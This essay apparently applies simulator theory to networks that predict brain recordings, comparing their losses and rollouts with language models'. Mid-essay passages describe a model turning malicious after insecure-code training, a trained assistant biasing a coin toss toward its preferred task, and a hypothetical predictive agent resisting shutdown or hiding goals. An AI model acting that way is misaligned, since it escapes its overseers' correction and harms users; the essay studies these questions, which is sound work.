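# Do brain-activity predictors simulate without wanting? Simulator theory applied to networks trained on neural recordings

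## What is a network trained on brain recordings, and why compare it with a language model?

A neural-activity predictor is an artificial neural network trained to predict recorded brain signals. Its input may be other signals from the same brain, what a person or animal sees and hears, or the animal's movements. Neuroscientists mostly want to use these networks in place of experiments. In *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, Weiler interviewed the Stanford researcher Dan Yamins, who hopes to use such a model to predict the effects of drugs and to plan magnetic stimulation for depression. These networks are trained much like large language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, which learn by predicting text.

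Simulator theory holds that a language model trained only to predict text can produce many characters with goals while having no goals itself. The question is whether the same is true of a network trained only to predict brain activity.

Suppose a volunteer has eaten nothing since the night before, and electrodes record her brain while she looks at photographs, some of them of food. A network receives the last ten seconds of the recording and predicts the next second. If it predicts well, and its prediction after a picture of bread fits a hungry person but not a full one, then its calculation must contain information about her hunger. That leaves open whether anything in the network wants food.

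The volunteer wants the bread. Training adjusted the network only to predict accurately, and a forecast can be accurate whether or not anybody eats. But in a living brain, the activity it predicts would accompany wanting food and might lead to a hand reaching for the bread. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) maintains that the simulator underlying a language model has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, whatever characters it generates. How far that applies to a network trained on brain recordings depends first on how similar its training is to a language model's.

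### Learning to predict text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, using the log loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

If a model gives "hungry" a probability of 0.6 in the sentence "She opened the fridge because she was hungry," its loss on that token is 0.51 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01, the loss would be 4.6. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

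In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) trace the breakthroughs of language models to unsupervised training, which doesn't require anyone to label the text by hand. They note that researchers increasingly apply such large pretrained models to the brain sciences, but warn that accurate prediction alone does not guarantee an understanding of what the model has captured.

A language model that has had only this training is a base model. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The same loop can run on neural data. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes networks trained on brain recordings by next-token prediction "or a related criterion", and notes that models trained to predict from the past alone can simulate neural activity.

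### What the instruments pick up

"Brain activity" covers several quite different measurements. The figures below are typical orders of magnitude, and particular instruments do better or worse.

| Recording | What it measures | Scale in time | Scale in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | Brief electrical pulses of neurons, from electrodes inside the brain | About a millisecond | Single neurons, often hundreds at once |
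| Calcium imaging | The glow of an indicator molecule as calcium enters active neurons, seen through a microscope | Tenths of a second to about a second | Single neurons, often thousands at once; mostly in animals |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltage at electrodes on the scalp | Milliseconds | Centimetres; the summed activity of millions of neurons |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | An image every second or two, with a lag of several seconds | A few millimetres, across the whole brain |

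*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) rates fMRI as high in spatial resolution and low in temporal resolution, and EEG as the reverse. The spatial resolution of fMRI is high only in relative terms, since one measuring point still pools signals from hundreds of thousands of neurons.

The data in the hungry volunteer's "next second" depend on the instrument. Spike recordings contain a thousand milliseconds of pulses from each neuron. An fMRI scanner produces about one image at most in that time, and the image mostly reflects neural activity that has already ended.

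### Forecasting, encoding and filling in

Researchers train these networks on three main prediction tasks. A forecaster predicts future activity from past activity, which is the task closest to next-token prediction and the one in the volunteer's case. *Artificial intelligence as a surrogate brain*, a review of the field by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes a simple fMRI network that forecasts from only the three preceding time steps.

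An encoding model predicts activity from a stimulus or from behaviour. In the best-known example, Andreas Tolias and his colleagues recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice while the animals watched action films, then trained a network to predict the neurons' responses. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), the network can also predict responses to kinds of images that were not in its training data. Unlike a forecasting model, an encoding model that receives only the photograph of bread must give the same prediction for the volunteer before and after breakfast, because its input is the same both times.

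In the remaining task, filling in, researchers hide some neurons or some stretches of time, and the network reconstructs the missing activity from the rest of the recording. Some language models also learn this way, by restoring words deleted from the middle of a sentence.

Decoding goes in the opposite direction, from brain activity to something outside it, such as speech, a movement or the picture on the screen. A decoder given the volunteer's recording might output the word "bread". It doesn't predict brain activity, so it doesn't meet the definition of a neural-activity predictor, although a predictor can be used for decoding. *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) starts from a model that predicts human brain responses and works backwards to the stimulus features that could have produced a given response.

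Neural-activity predictors are often discussed alongside networks trained on ordinary tasks such as recognising objects. Yamins told Weiler that, for about a decade, researchers have found that these networks develop internal activity that predicts brain recordings surprisingly well. They learned from pictures and labels, whereas a neural-activity predictor learns directly from the recordings. Yamins says this approach came later because there was nowhere near enough data.

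### A hidden state and a partial view of it

Most of these models fit one general form. Zhang and colleagues write it as two equations:

dx/dt = F(x, u) + ξ

y = h(x) + η

x is the state of the brain at a given moment, which nobody observes in full. F is the rule by which that state changes, and the network has to learn it. u is input from outside, such as a photograph or a pulse of stimulation, and ξ is noise, which covers every change in the brain's state that the rule leaves out. In the second equation, which describes the instrument, the function h turns the hidden state into the recording y, and η is measurement error.

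In the volunteer's case, x includes the effects of her empty stomach on her brain, u includes the bread, and y is the voltage at the electrodes. Training adjusts F and h until the predicted recording is close to the real one. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the network receives a window of past measurements and predicts the next several, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and measurement.

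That loss is calculated using only y. The true x is not in the data, so the network's internal state needs to match the volunteer's brain only as far as this improves the forecast. Two very different hidden states work equally well if they produce the same recordings. The review simplifies further by setting y equal to x, which treats the measured signal as the state. Hunger then has no variable of its own and can affect the forecast only through the inputs or its traces in the recent signal.

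Text loosely fits the same scheme if x is the situation that produced the words and y is the words. This is an analogy; a language model's training doesn't specify a hidden state either.

### The loss on a single spike

Squared error suits smooth signals such as EEG and fMRI. Spikes are counts, mostly zeros and ones, and the usual choice for them is the Poisson loss. The network outputs an expected count r for each neuron in each short bin of time. If spikes arrive at random at that rate, the probability of seeing k of them is

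P(k) = r^k · e^(−r) / k!

Taking the negative logarithm gives r − k log r + log k!. The last term does not depend on the network's output, so training can ignore it. What remains is the rate minus the count times the log of the rate:

loss = r − k log r

Suppose the network predicts that a neuron will fire 5 times a second, and the bins are 20 milliseconds long. The expected count per bin is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. If the neuron stays silent, which should happen in about 90 per cent of bins, the loss is 0.1. If it fires once, the loss is 0.1 − log 0.1, or about 2.4.

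Over many bins, the average loss is lowest when the predicted rate equals the true one. For a neuron that averages 0.1 spikes per bin, predicting 0.1 gives an average loss of 0.330. The loss rises to 0.361 if the network predicts 0.2, and to 0.350 if it predicts 0.05.

If a language model gave a probability of 0.1 to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log 0.1, or 2.3. The loss for the single spike was 2.4. The two losses are comparable because each is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. (This is exact for zero or one spike, because the ignored term is then zero.) Squared error can be derived in the same way by assuming bell-shaped noise of fixed width. None of these losses contains a term for food, or for anything else that might happen after the prediction.

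A token is a choice among tens of thousands of alternatives and usually means something to a reader, while a 20-millisecond bin from one neuron nearly always contains no spikes. The volunteer's hunger could show up only as slight shifts in firing rate across many neurons and many bins. The Poisson output is also a single number per neuron, whereas a language model can produce any probability distribution over its vocabulary.

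### Why anyone would train on brains

Whole brain emulation is an older goal than training networks on brain recordings. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe the aim of emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail, which they say requires, among other things, mapping the brain's structure. Training on recordings skips this mapping, and several authors have argued that it could still achieve much of the same aim.

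The essayist Gwern made an early case for training networks on brain recordings in the 2018 essay *WBE and DRL* (whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning). Gwern calls the approach brain imitation learning and credits the idea to an online commentator, starspawn0. In one version, many people look at the same images while an instrument records their brains, and a single network learns to match each person's activity in turn. The aim is to learn what the brains have in common, not to copy any particular person. Gwern thinks such a network could reach human-level general intelligence well before anyone emulates a whole brain, but acknowledges that the methods so far are not necessarily the best at any task and that a simpler approach with more data probably tends to do better.

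*A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) goes much further. It proposes that a model trained only to predict an animal's neural activity and behaviour could become functionally indistinguishable from the animal, possibly including its conscious states, without anyone having worked out the mechanisms. The argument rests on a conjecture that behaviour and experience depend on which neural states occur and in what order, not on what caused them. As support, Mitelut cites brain surgery on awake patients, in which electrical stimulation can produce emotions, images and even a felt desire to act. This shows that an outside cause can set off an experience in a living brain, which is far from showing that a computer with no living brain attached could have one.

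Mitelut also compares amounts of data. Recording 15 rodents for two years at 128 sites each, a thousand times a second, would yield on the order of 100 trillion measurements, about the number of tokens he estimates for GPT-4. The arithmetic is right, but measurements taken a millisecond apart at one site largely repeat each other, so the comparison overstates how much information the recordings would contain. He leaves open the empirical question of whether workable emulators are possible.

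Donoso's proposal, the most recent, concerns human data. He treats everything a person writes or does as a projection of their brain activity, so recordings might hold information that the person's writing leaves out. For instance, when someone chooses a word, activity in reward-related regions could reveal how much they expected from it, and other regions could show hesitation or effort. If he is right, this matters for the case of the hungry volunteer, because a recording may contain part of the process of wanting, whereas text mostly contains reports and descriptions of it. Donoso admits that inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is not straightforward.

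Donoso's training methods, however, go beyond prediction. One of them adds a brain-derived value signal to the reward that developers already use to tune language models to human ratings. A model tuned this way is no longer a pure predictor, so an argument about pure predictors would need further work to cover it. The smaller network he suggests for estimating the brain signal where no recording exists would be a pure predictor. Donoso describes the paper as theoretical and does not set out to show that any particular algorithm works.

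None of these three proposals demonstrates a working model of a human brain. Partial models exist, including the mouse network and networks that predict human fMRI responses to sights and language. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* reports that models of neural activity partly generalise across species, brain regions and tasks. But Weiler said in the Yamins interview that no simulation of a whole brain existed yet, and Tolias, speaking to Stanford Medicine, described digital twins of "at least parts of the human brain" as something for the future.

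No published text appears to apply simulator theory to networks of this kind, so any answer about the volunteer has to be inferred from two separate literatures. The closest is a short blog post, Cosmic Echo's *Possibilities for low-fidelity mind uploading*, which imagines a network trained to predict the next sample of EEG from thousands of people and compares it with base language models. It estimates that training would need 84 million hours of recording, although its own assumptions (120 billion tokens at three a second) give about 11 million. Both figures far exceed the roughly 2,500 hours used to train LaBraM, one of the large EEG models that Zhang and colleagues list. The post calls the imagined result a working mind upload. *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* similarly argues from the success of language models to networks trained on brain-implant data, and describes them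 as near-copies of the people recorded. Both texts treat predicting a mind as enough to have one, and neither discusses whether the predictor might lack the wants of the person it predicts.

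## What does it mean to say that a language model simulates people but wants nothing?

The argument that a predictor can lack the wants of the people it predicts comes mainly from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay draws on long experience with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. janus calls such a model a simulator because, when a program samples from it in a loop, the text unfolds step by step like a simulated process. One run of the loop is called a rollout, and the people and things that appear in it are called simulacra (singular: simulacrum).

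A base model can be given two different story openings. In one, a woman who has eaten nothing since the night before notices a loaf on the table. In the other, a guard brings a loaf to a prisoner on the twentieth day of a hunger strike. A good base model will probably have the woman eat and the prisoner refuse the bread. The same weights produce both continuations, and only the choice of opening, which researchers call conditioning, differs. On janus's account, the woman wants to eat and the prisoner wants to continue the strike, but the model wants neither.

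### The argument as four premises

janus does not number the steps of the argument, but they come to this:

1. Training rewards accurate prediction of one step at a time, under a proper scoring rule.
2. Nobody acts on the model's outputs during training, so nothing rewards steering the world.
3. The same trained model will simulate agents with opposite goals.
4. The goals therefore belong to the simulacra and not to the model.

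A proper scoring rule (premise 1), such as the log loss, grades forecasts so that the forecaster does best by giving the true probabilities. If prisoners in stories like this refuse the bread 70 per cent of the time, a model that gives refusal a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. The loss rises to 0.76 at a probability of 0.9 and to 0.69 at 0.5. An agent that wanted the prisoner to hold out would choose refusal every time, which would raise its loss. The loss doesn't favour skill either. Human writing is full of bad chess moves and failed plans, and the loss falls when the model predicts them correctly.

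In a footnote, janus qualifies "one step at a time." In the usual design of language model, the computation at an early word also feeds into the predictions at later words, so training adjusts it to be useful there too. It can help only by storing information, because the training text is already written and the model can't change later words to make them easier to predict.

That is also the point of premise 2. If a model in training assigns a high probability to the prisoner eating, but the author wrote that he refused, the loss is high and the next prediction starts from the refusal, so the mistake doesn't change the story. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system's actions change what it encounters next, and its reward depends on what follows.

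janus illustrates the difference with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. A network of this type that drew anime characters always chose poses that hid the hands, because hands are hard to draw. It could avoid them because it controlled what it drew. A base model in training has to predict whatever comes next, however difficult.

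janus uses this against the idea that a language model is an agent whose goal is to predict well. Such an agent would have reasons to make its text more predictable, to improve itself and to resist being switched off, and the training rewards none of these things. Of course, training can produce things that it doesn't reward, and janus says openly that the argument assumes it has not given the model some other objective.

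Premise 3 is what janus calls prediction orthogonality: "A model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents who optimize toward any objectives", as competently as the model's own abilities allow. The name refers to an older thesis, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If agents can have any goal, and a good enough predictor can predict any agent, then it can predict agents with any goal. A better predictor doesn't have to predict better agents. As it improves, its simulated prisoners should become more like real prisoners, including the ones who give in. The thesis is about what prediction allows in principle, and the agents a particular model can simulate will depend on its training data.

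janus supports premise 4 with an analogy to physics. The same physical laws apply to a student who passes an exam and to one who fails it. Knowledge and goals belong to particular arrangements of matter, such as the students, rather than to the laws. janus makes the same distinction in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, although none of the rules is about movement. On this view, a language model is a rule for how text continues, and the woman's hunger belongs to the text rather than to the rule.

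The comparison is partly weak because, as janus acknowledges, laws and arrangements play different roles in physics and in a language model. The laws of physics contain nothing about the student. A language model's weights, which correspond to those laws, supply what prisons are like, how long people can fast and what guards tend to say, because a two-line opening contains almost nothing about the prisoner. Weights that contain this much could conceivably contain a preference as well.

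Premise 4 also does not follow strictly from premise 3. An actor who plays a miser one night and a philanthropist the next can still have desires of their own, such as wanting to be paid. janus reports that Gwern, the essayist who made the early case for training networks on brain recordings, has described GPT as an agent that only cares about playing roles. janus replies that an agent behind the roles is an additional hypothesis, and that nothing in the model's behaviour has yet required it. This is an argument from simplicity, and most of the support for the conclusion comes from premises 1 and 2, which explain why training would not have given the model a goal.

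None of the four premises mentions words. janus applies the term "simulator" to any model trained with a predictive loss on data that supply their own targets, "invariant to architecture or data type", and gives language, code, pixels and game states as examples. This definition covers brain recordings, although janus doesn't list them, so by that definition the theory applies to a forecaster trained on the hungry volunteer's recording. A given forecaster may or may not also meet the six more specific criteria that janus lists.

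### An encyclopedia that contradicts itself

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested part of this picture on a network small enough to check. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article is a list of ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, with the types equally common, and trained a network to predict them without labels showing who wrote each one.

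The trained network wrote as distinct types of author. Of its articles, 31 per cent fitted an A-type author, 33 per cent a B-type author, and the remaining 36 per cent only an O-type author. Andreas could also identify the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When he set the starting state to the A-type average, the network wrote like an A-type author 89 per cent of the time.

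From this he claims that real language models, when predicting text, sometimes infer a rough and partial version of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it. He also claims that what they infer influences what they generate, much as a writer's intentions influence what she writes. He argues that the network as a whole is not such an author, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next, and that a belief exists only for the author the network is modelling at the time.

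The encyclopedia example tests beliefs, though, and its writers have no desires. Andreas also surveys published experiments with real text on intentions, beliefs and desires. In one of the experiments on intentions, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive, with 92 per cent accuracy. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value made the generated reviews favourable or unfavourable, but a reviewer's attitude to a product is quite different from a goal.

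Andreas is also less absolute than janus. When a language model simulates goal-directed behaviour, he is willing to say it has beliefs and goals in the sense that a robot's planning software has them.

### Role-play and the Assistant

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds take the stricter position that the simulator does not have even simulated beliefs, preferences or goals. They are talking mainly about the base model. Their best illustration is a game of twenty questions, in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. If the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person then has it regenerate that reply, it sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, because it had never settled on one.

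They think the same is true of characters. At any point in a conversation, the model's probabilities cover many characters who could have produced the text so far, and each new sentence narrows the range. They take no position on whether the network represents any of these characters separately.

The game shows that the model had not settled on one object, but it doesn't show that the model has no goals. The paper also isn't independent support for *Simulators*, since janus has described it as a re-presentation of the same ideas.

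Most people never use a base model. Companies train it further until it reliably answers as a helpful assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, extend the simulator view to these assistants. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many personas, or recognisable characters, from its training text. Further training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that character. They credit the general idea to Andreas, janus and others, and their own contribution is largely to collect the evidence.

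When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, it also began to produce text expressing a desire to harm people. This makes more sense if the training changed which character the model simulates than if it taught only a coding habit, because someone who secretly plants flaws in other people's code is more likely to be malicious in general. This explanation also predicts how to prevent the effect. If the requests in the training examples openly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the model's other replies do not become malicious.

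Marks and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-4o's internal activity, which found a pattern with strong control over this kind of misbehaviour. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Other researchers found a direction in the internal activity of several assistant models that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The base models also have this direction, and in them it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on characters that the model learned before its assistant training.

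A coin-toss test bears more directly on whether a model wants anything. In one version, a user offers a harmless probability problem if the coin lands heads, and asks for the best way to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text breaks off just before the result, so the model continues the user's words, not the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants of the test, it leaned towards the result that led to the task it preferred. Its base model typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

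The base model's result is what we would expect if premise 4 is true, although one kind of coin toss is a narrow test. The other result suggests that further training can spread the Assistant's preferences into text the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the model has taken on preferences of its own and that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model generates. They are unsure whether all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from its personas, and they suggest that an implied author or storyline may steer those personas.

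### Does anything inside the model run a simulation?

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting all the text on the internet is harder than being the cleverest person who wrote any of it. For example, there is probably a list online of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the line "8633, 89, 97" could have picked the two primes and multiplied them. A language model receives 8633 first and has to work out 89, so following the writer's steps in their original order would not help. Yudkowsky concludes that these models are predictors, not imitators or simulators.

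Oliver Habryka makes a similar objection in a review of janus's essay. He takes a simulator to be something that predicts a system by stepping it forward in time, and he would be surprised if language models worked that way inside. He compares them to human actors, who do much thinking that their characters never do, such as working out which scenes will be hard to perform. He also says the essay led readers to make bad predictions. Some concluded that language models could never do better than humans at a task, because they only simulate humans. Others thought that making the models larger was safe, because it would only make the simulation more faithful.

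The essay's defenders replied that "simulation" describes sampling from the model, not the model's internal workings. The simulated world is the text, each new token is one time step, and the model is the rule that produces the next step. This leaves open how the network computes each step, and it may well use ordinary problem-solving. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* similarly argues that people use "GPT" to mean two things, only one of which is rightly called a simulator. janus had already distinguished the trained network from the procedure that calls it repeatedly to extend a text.

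Habryka answered that in this sense the word rules out very little. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, also continues a game step by step. But the word does mark a real difference, because AlphaZero wouldn't continue a Magnus Carlsen game in his style if given the first twenty moves. Its training taught it to choose winning moves, whoever had been playing, while a base model's training teaches it to predict what that particular player or writer would have done next. janus has since said that the essay mostly makes obvious and uncontroversial claims, and that most readers who found it controversial had misunderstood it.

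I would be a mistake to treat this reply as free of cost.

If "simulator" describes only the text that sampling produces, we can't use the term to infer what the network contains. A network that wants nothing could produce opposite characters, but so could one with a goal of its own that never shows in its predictions. The case that the network wants nothing then depends on premises 1 and 2. Yudkowsky's example somewhat weakens even that case, because a task that requires general problem-solving might also produce goal-directed machinery inside the network, which janus treats as a failure of inner alignment.

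### Characters who drift the same way

If a model added nothing of its own, characters with different aims in different stories should act differently. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ANIMASK*. They stopped each of 40 stories a little past the middle and gave every main character a written persona with goals, relationships and memories. A language model then played all the main characters, with nothing directing the plot. The researchers repeated this with six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and compared the results with the original human-written endings.

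Under all six models, the replays were on average less eventful, darker in mood and cooler in their relationships than the original stories, and they left more unresolved. Only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 originals settled their central conflict. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but under all six models the replay ends without her accepting or refusing it.

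When the researchers interviewed the characters during the replays, the answers still matched the personas closely, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. To find the source of the drift, the researchers identified 3,846 decision points and had the model make each decision again without the persona. Their main analysis used the 2,824 decision points from characters that had passed the interviews.

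At about three-quarters of these decision points, the model's default choice already fit the persona. The persona demonstrably changed how forcefully the character acted at fewer than one in five. The default was less forceful than the persona required at about one in six, and more forceful at about one in ten.

The six models were not neutral about what their characters did, but none of them was a base model. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out, removing the persona leaves the habits of a trained assistant rather than what the model learned from text alone. Training a model to be a harmless assistant is likely to make it cautious, but confirming that would require a comparison with base models. The study also had only one human ending per story, so some of the drift might appear whenever someone else continues the story. Other language models also ran the story worlds and judged the results.

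Even in a base model, a shared drift would not amount to a goal, just as friction slows everything that moves without having a goal. Better evidence would be a model that found another route to the same outcome when someone blocked the first, but the study did not test for that. A base model does not treat all outcomes alike, since it is more likely to produce whatever was common in its training text, but Premise 4 requires only that it has no stake in which outcome occurs.

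### Having no goals and producing many characters

The claim that a simulator has no goals is separate from the claim that it can produce many characters, though discussions of simulators often conflate them. A novelist has goals and still produces many characters, and a network trained only on one man's diary might have no goals but produce only him. Machine-learning researchers use the term "behaviour cloning" for training a model to copy a demonstrator, usually a single one. janus thinks the term is too narrow for a language model, which learns from a vast number of people and can combine what it has learned into people who never existed.

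Premises 1 and 2 are about training, and they support the claim that the model has no goals, regardless of how many people are in the data. Premise 3, the claim about many characters, is evidence about goals because a network that writes for both the hungry woman and the hunger striker can't share the wants of both.

The diary provides no such evidence. If the diarist longs to leave his village, he will long to leave it in nearly every rollout, and we can't tell from the text alone whether the longing belongs to the network or only to the man it simulates. The encyclopedia example has the same problem. Andreas concluded that the network had no beliefs of its own because it contradicted itself between articles. If all the authors had been A-type, the network would presumably have written consistent A-type articles, and Andreas would have lost that reason, even though the training method was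 the same.

A forecaster trained only on the hungry volunteer would be like the diary. Its training would not reward it for getting her fed, but it would always predict the brain activity of someone who wanted to eat. A version of the coin toss might help to distinguish predicting a want from having one. If a random sequence decides whether the next photograph shows bread, a forecaster with no stake in the outcome should give the brain activity that follows bread its true probability.

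## Which brain-activity predictors are simulators in the same sense?

The forecaster trained on the hungry volunteer fits janus's broad definition of a simulator. In an appendix to the essay, janus applies a stricter test, listing six properties of GPT and checking other systems against them, but warns that the category has fuzzy boundaries. BERT, a language model that learns by restoring deleted words, lacks only the ability to generate rollouts, and behaviour cloning lacks only the separation between the simulator and what it simulates.

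janus never applied the six properties to brain recordings, so the entries below are inferences from how each kind of network learns.

| Property | Forecaster | Encoding model | Masked model (fills in hidden data) | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised: the data supply their own targets | Yes | No; the input is a stimulus or behaviour, the target a recording | Yes | No; the input is a recording, the target something outside the brain |
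| Simulation objective: training rewards faithful transition probabilities | Yes, if the loss scores a whole distribution | No; it learns responses | Roughly, as with BERT | No |
| Rollouts: the model naturally carries a process forward in time | Yes, if its output can become its input | No | No | No |
| Simulator and simulacrum differ: one model, many simulated things | Yes, if the recordings cover varied brains or states | Weakly; it predicts many responses but runs no process | Yes, on the same condition as a forecaster | No; it simulates no brain |
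| Stochastic: the model outputs probabilities | Depends on the loss | Depends on the loss | Depends on the loss | Depends on the loss |
| Evidential: the input is partial evidence for an uncertain prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only a forecaster can have all six properties, and many forecasters don't. The usual gaps are rollouts and probabilities.

### Forecasting up to half a minute ahead

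*POCO* (Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) introduces a forecaster for calcium imaging and tests it on five sets of recordings from zebrafish larvae, mice and the worm *C. elegans*. The model receives the last 48 time steps of every recorded neuron and outputs the next 16 all at once. The length of a step depends on the microscope, so 16 steps cover about 15 seconds in the slowest zebrafish recordings and 3 seconds in the mouse recordings. One part of the network extrapolates each neuron from its own history. Another part summarises the whole population and adjusts the first part's calculation, so each neuron's forecast also depends on the activity of the other recorded neurons.

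Calcium signals change slowly, which makes it surprisingly hard to beat a forecast that just repeats the last value. The researchers therefore measured POCO against that copying method:

score = 1 − (model's squared error ÷ copying's squared error)

After training on many sessions together, POCO scored 0.525 on one of the zebrafish datasets, so its error was slightly less than half the error from copying. It scored 0.440 on the other zebrafish dataset, 0.420 on the mice, and 0.364 and 0.213 on the two worm datasets. On the second worm dataset, the per-neuron part alone scored higher, at 0.274.

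A single POCO network can forecast neural activity in many animals of one species, so it isn't identical to any one of them. But it receives a learned code for the recording session and for each neuron, whereas a language model has to infer from the text what sort of author it is predicting. For a new animal, the researchers fit new codes, which takes 200 training steps and less than 15 seconds.

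POCO outputs one number per neuron per step rather than probabilities, and squared error is lowest on average when that number is the average of the possible futures. Suppose the volunteer's signal is equally likely to rise to +1, if she looks at the bread, or fall to −1, if she looks away. The best forecast is 0, even though the signal will not be 0 in either case. Its average squared error is 1, while a forecast of +1 would have an average squared error of 2.

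*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models forecast activity across nearly a whole brain. Its data come from 71,721 neurons in one zebrafish larva, recorded every 0.9 seconds for about two hours while the larva saw nine kinds of visual display. A model receives the last 4 or 256 time steps of activity, roughly four seconds or four minutes, and predicts the next 32, about half a minute.

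ZAPBench scores each step by absolute error, which favours forecasting the median of the possible futures. If a neuron were at 0 nine times out of ten and at 1 otherwise, the best forecast would be that it never fires. That forecast would have an average error of 0.1, compared with 0.18 for forecasting the neuron's average of 0.1. Calcium traces are smoother than this, but absolute error still doesn't reward a model for representing rare events as possible.

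The most accurate models in the benchmark worked on the three-dimensional video of the brain instead of on separate traces for each neuron. To predict the twentieth step, the video network takes the recording and the number 20 and outputs that frame directly, without calculating the nineteen before it. Neither this network nor POCO has to take its own predictions as input to complete its test, but POCO's outputs are the same kind of data as its inputs, so a program could append them to the history.

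Some ZAPBench models may also receive the stimulus that the fish will see during the half-minute forecast period, which makes them part forecaster and part encoding model. That alone doesn't disqualify them as simulators, because janus gives all six properties to learned environment models in reinforcement learning, which predict the next state from the current state and an external action.

But a rollout needs someone to supply the stimulus. In one of the zebrafish conditions, a striped pattern moved beneath the fish, and the apparatus adjusted the pattern's speed in real time according to how hard the fish tried to swim. If a simulated fish swims harder than the real one did, the recorded pattern is no longer the right input, so a full simulation would need to model the apparatus as well. A language model mostly avoids this problem because it generates characters and their surroundings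 in the same text.

### Why long rollouts can fail

Rollouts are useful because separate forecasts may not fit together. Suppose a signal will stay at +1 for the next 16 steps or stay at −1 for all of them, with equal probability. A network that forecasts every step directly could correctly give each value a probability of 0.5 at each step. But drawing each step separately from those probabilities would produce a signal that kept jumping between the two values. In a rollout, the first draw becomes part of the input. If it is +1, a good model will predict +1 for the second step and every step after it. Language models generate coherent sentences in the same way.

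Forecasts do get worse the further ahead they reach. Duan and colleagues found that POCO's error rose gradually over its 16 steps, and *Forecasting the Brain* (Duan and Rajan, 2026) reports the same for every model it compared. One ZAPBench baseline, which forecasts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, gives a rough measure of how quickly the present state stops being useful. With the long history available, the best version averaged the last 4 steps to forecast the first 10, and the last 128 steps to forecast the rest. Beyond about nine seconds, a neuron's average over the previous two minutes was a better guide than its most recent activity.

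Part of this decline would remain even if the model were perfect. Take a signal that keeps nine-tenths of its value at each step and adds some random noise:

next value = 0.9 × present value + noise

If the noise has a variance of 0.19, the signal's variance stays at 1. The best forecast using this exact rule has an average squared error of 0.19 one step ahead and 0.97 sixteen steps ahead. Always guessing zero would give an error of 1, so the sixteen-step forecast is only slightly better than that, and no network could improve it.

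Suppose a program feeds that forecaster's best guess back in as the next input. Each guess is nine-tenths of the present value, so after 16 steps the signal has shrunk to 19 per cent of its starting value. It fades to a flat line while the real signal goes on fluctuating. If the program instead adds a new random noise value to the guess at each step, the generated signal keeps fluctuating just as the real one does. A network that outputs only averages, like POCO, needs an added source of randomness to generate lifelike activity.

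The usual scores penalise realistic simulations. A perfect simulator of this signal, sampled for 16 steps, has an average squared error of 1.93 against the real signal, while copying the last value has an error of 1.63. The simulator does worse because it produces one possible future, which usually differs from the one that happened. To find out whether a rollout resembles brain activity, researchers would have to compare its general features with real recordings, such as its rhythms, its range of firing rates and how closely neurons vary together. Prediction scores like those for POCO and ZAPBench don't measure this resemblance.

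A real network also makes mistakes, and in a rollout each mistake becomes part of the next input. If every step adds an error of size e, and the brain's dynamics multiply any existing error by a, the total error after 16 steps is

e × (1 + a + a² + … + a¹⁵)

With e at 1 per cent and a at 1.1, the total comes to 36 per cent. With a at 0.9, it stays below 10 per cent however long the rollout continues. Growing errors are the most dangerous because the input may soon look like nothing in the training data. Training does little to ensure sensible output on such input, so a model that is excellent at predicting one step ahead may still drift into activity that no brain produces.

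A comparison by Duan and colleagues seems to show this. They tested an autoregressive Transformer, which, like a language model, uses its earlier predictions to make later ones. When trained on single sessions, it did worse than copying on four of the five datasets. When trained across sessions, it scored −0.777 on the zebrafish dataset where POCO scored 0.525, so its error was nearly 1.8 times that of copying.

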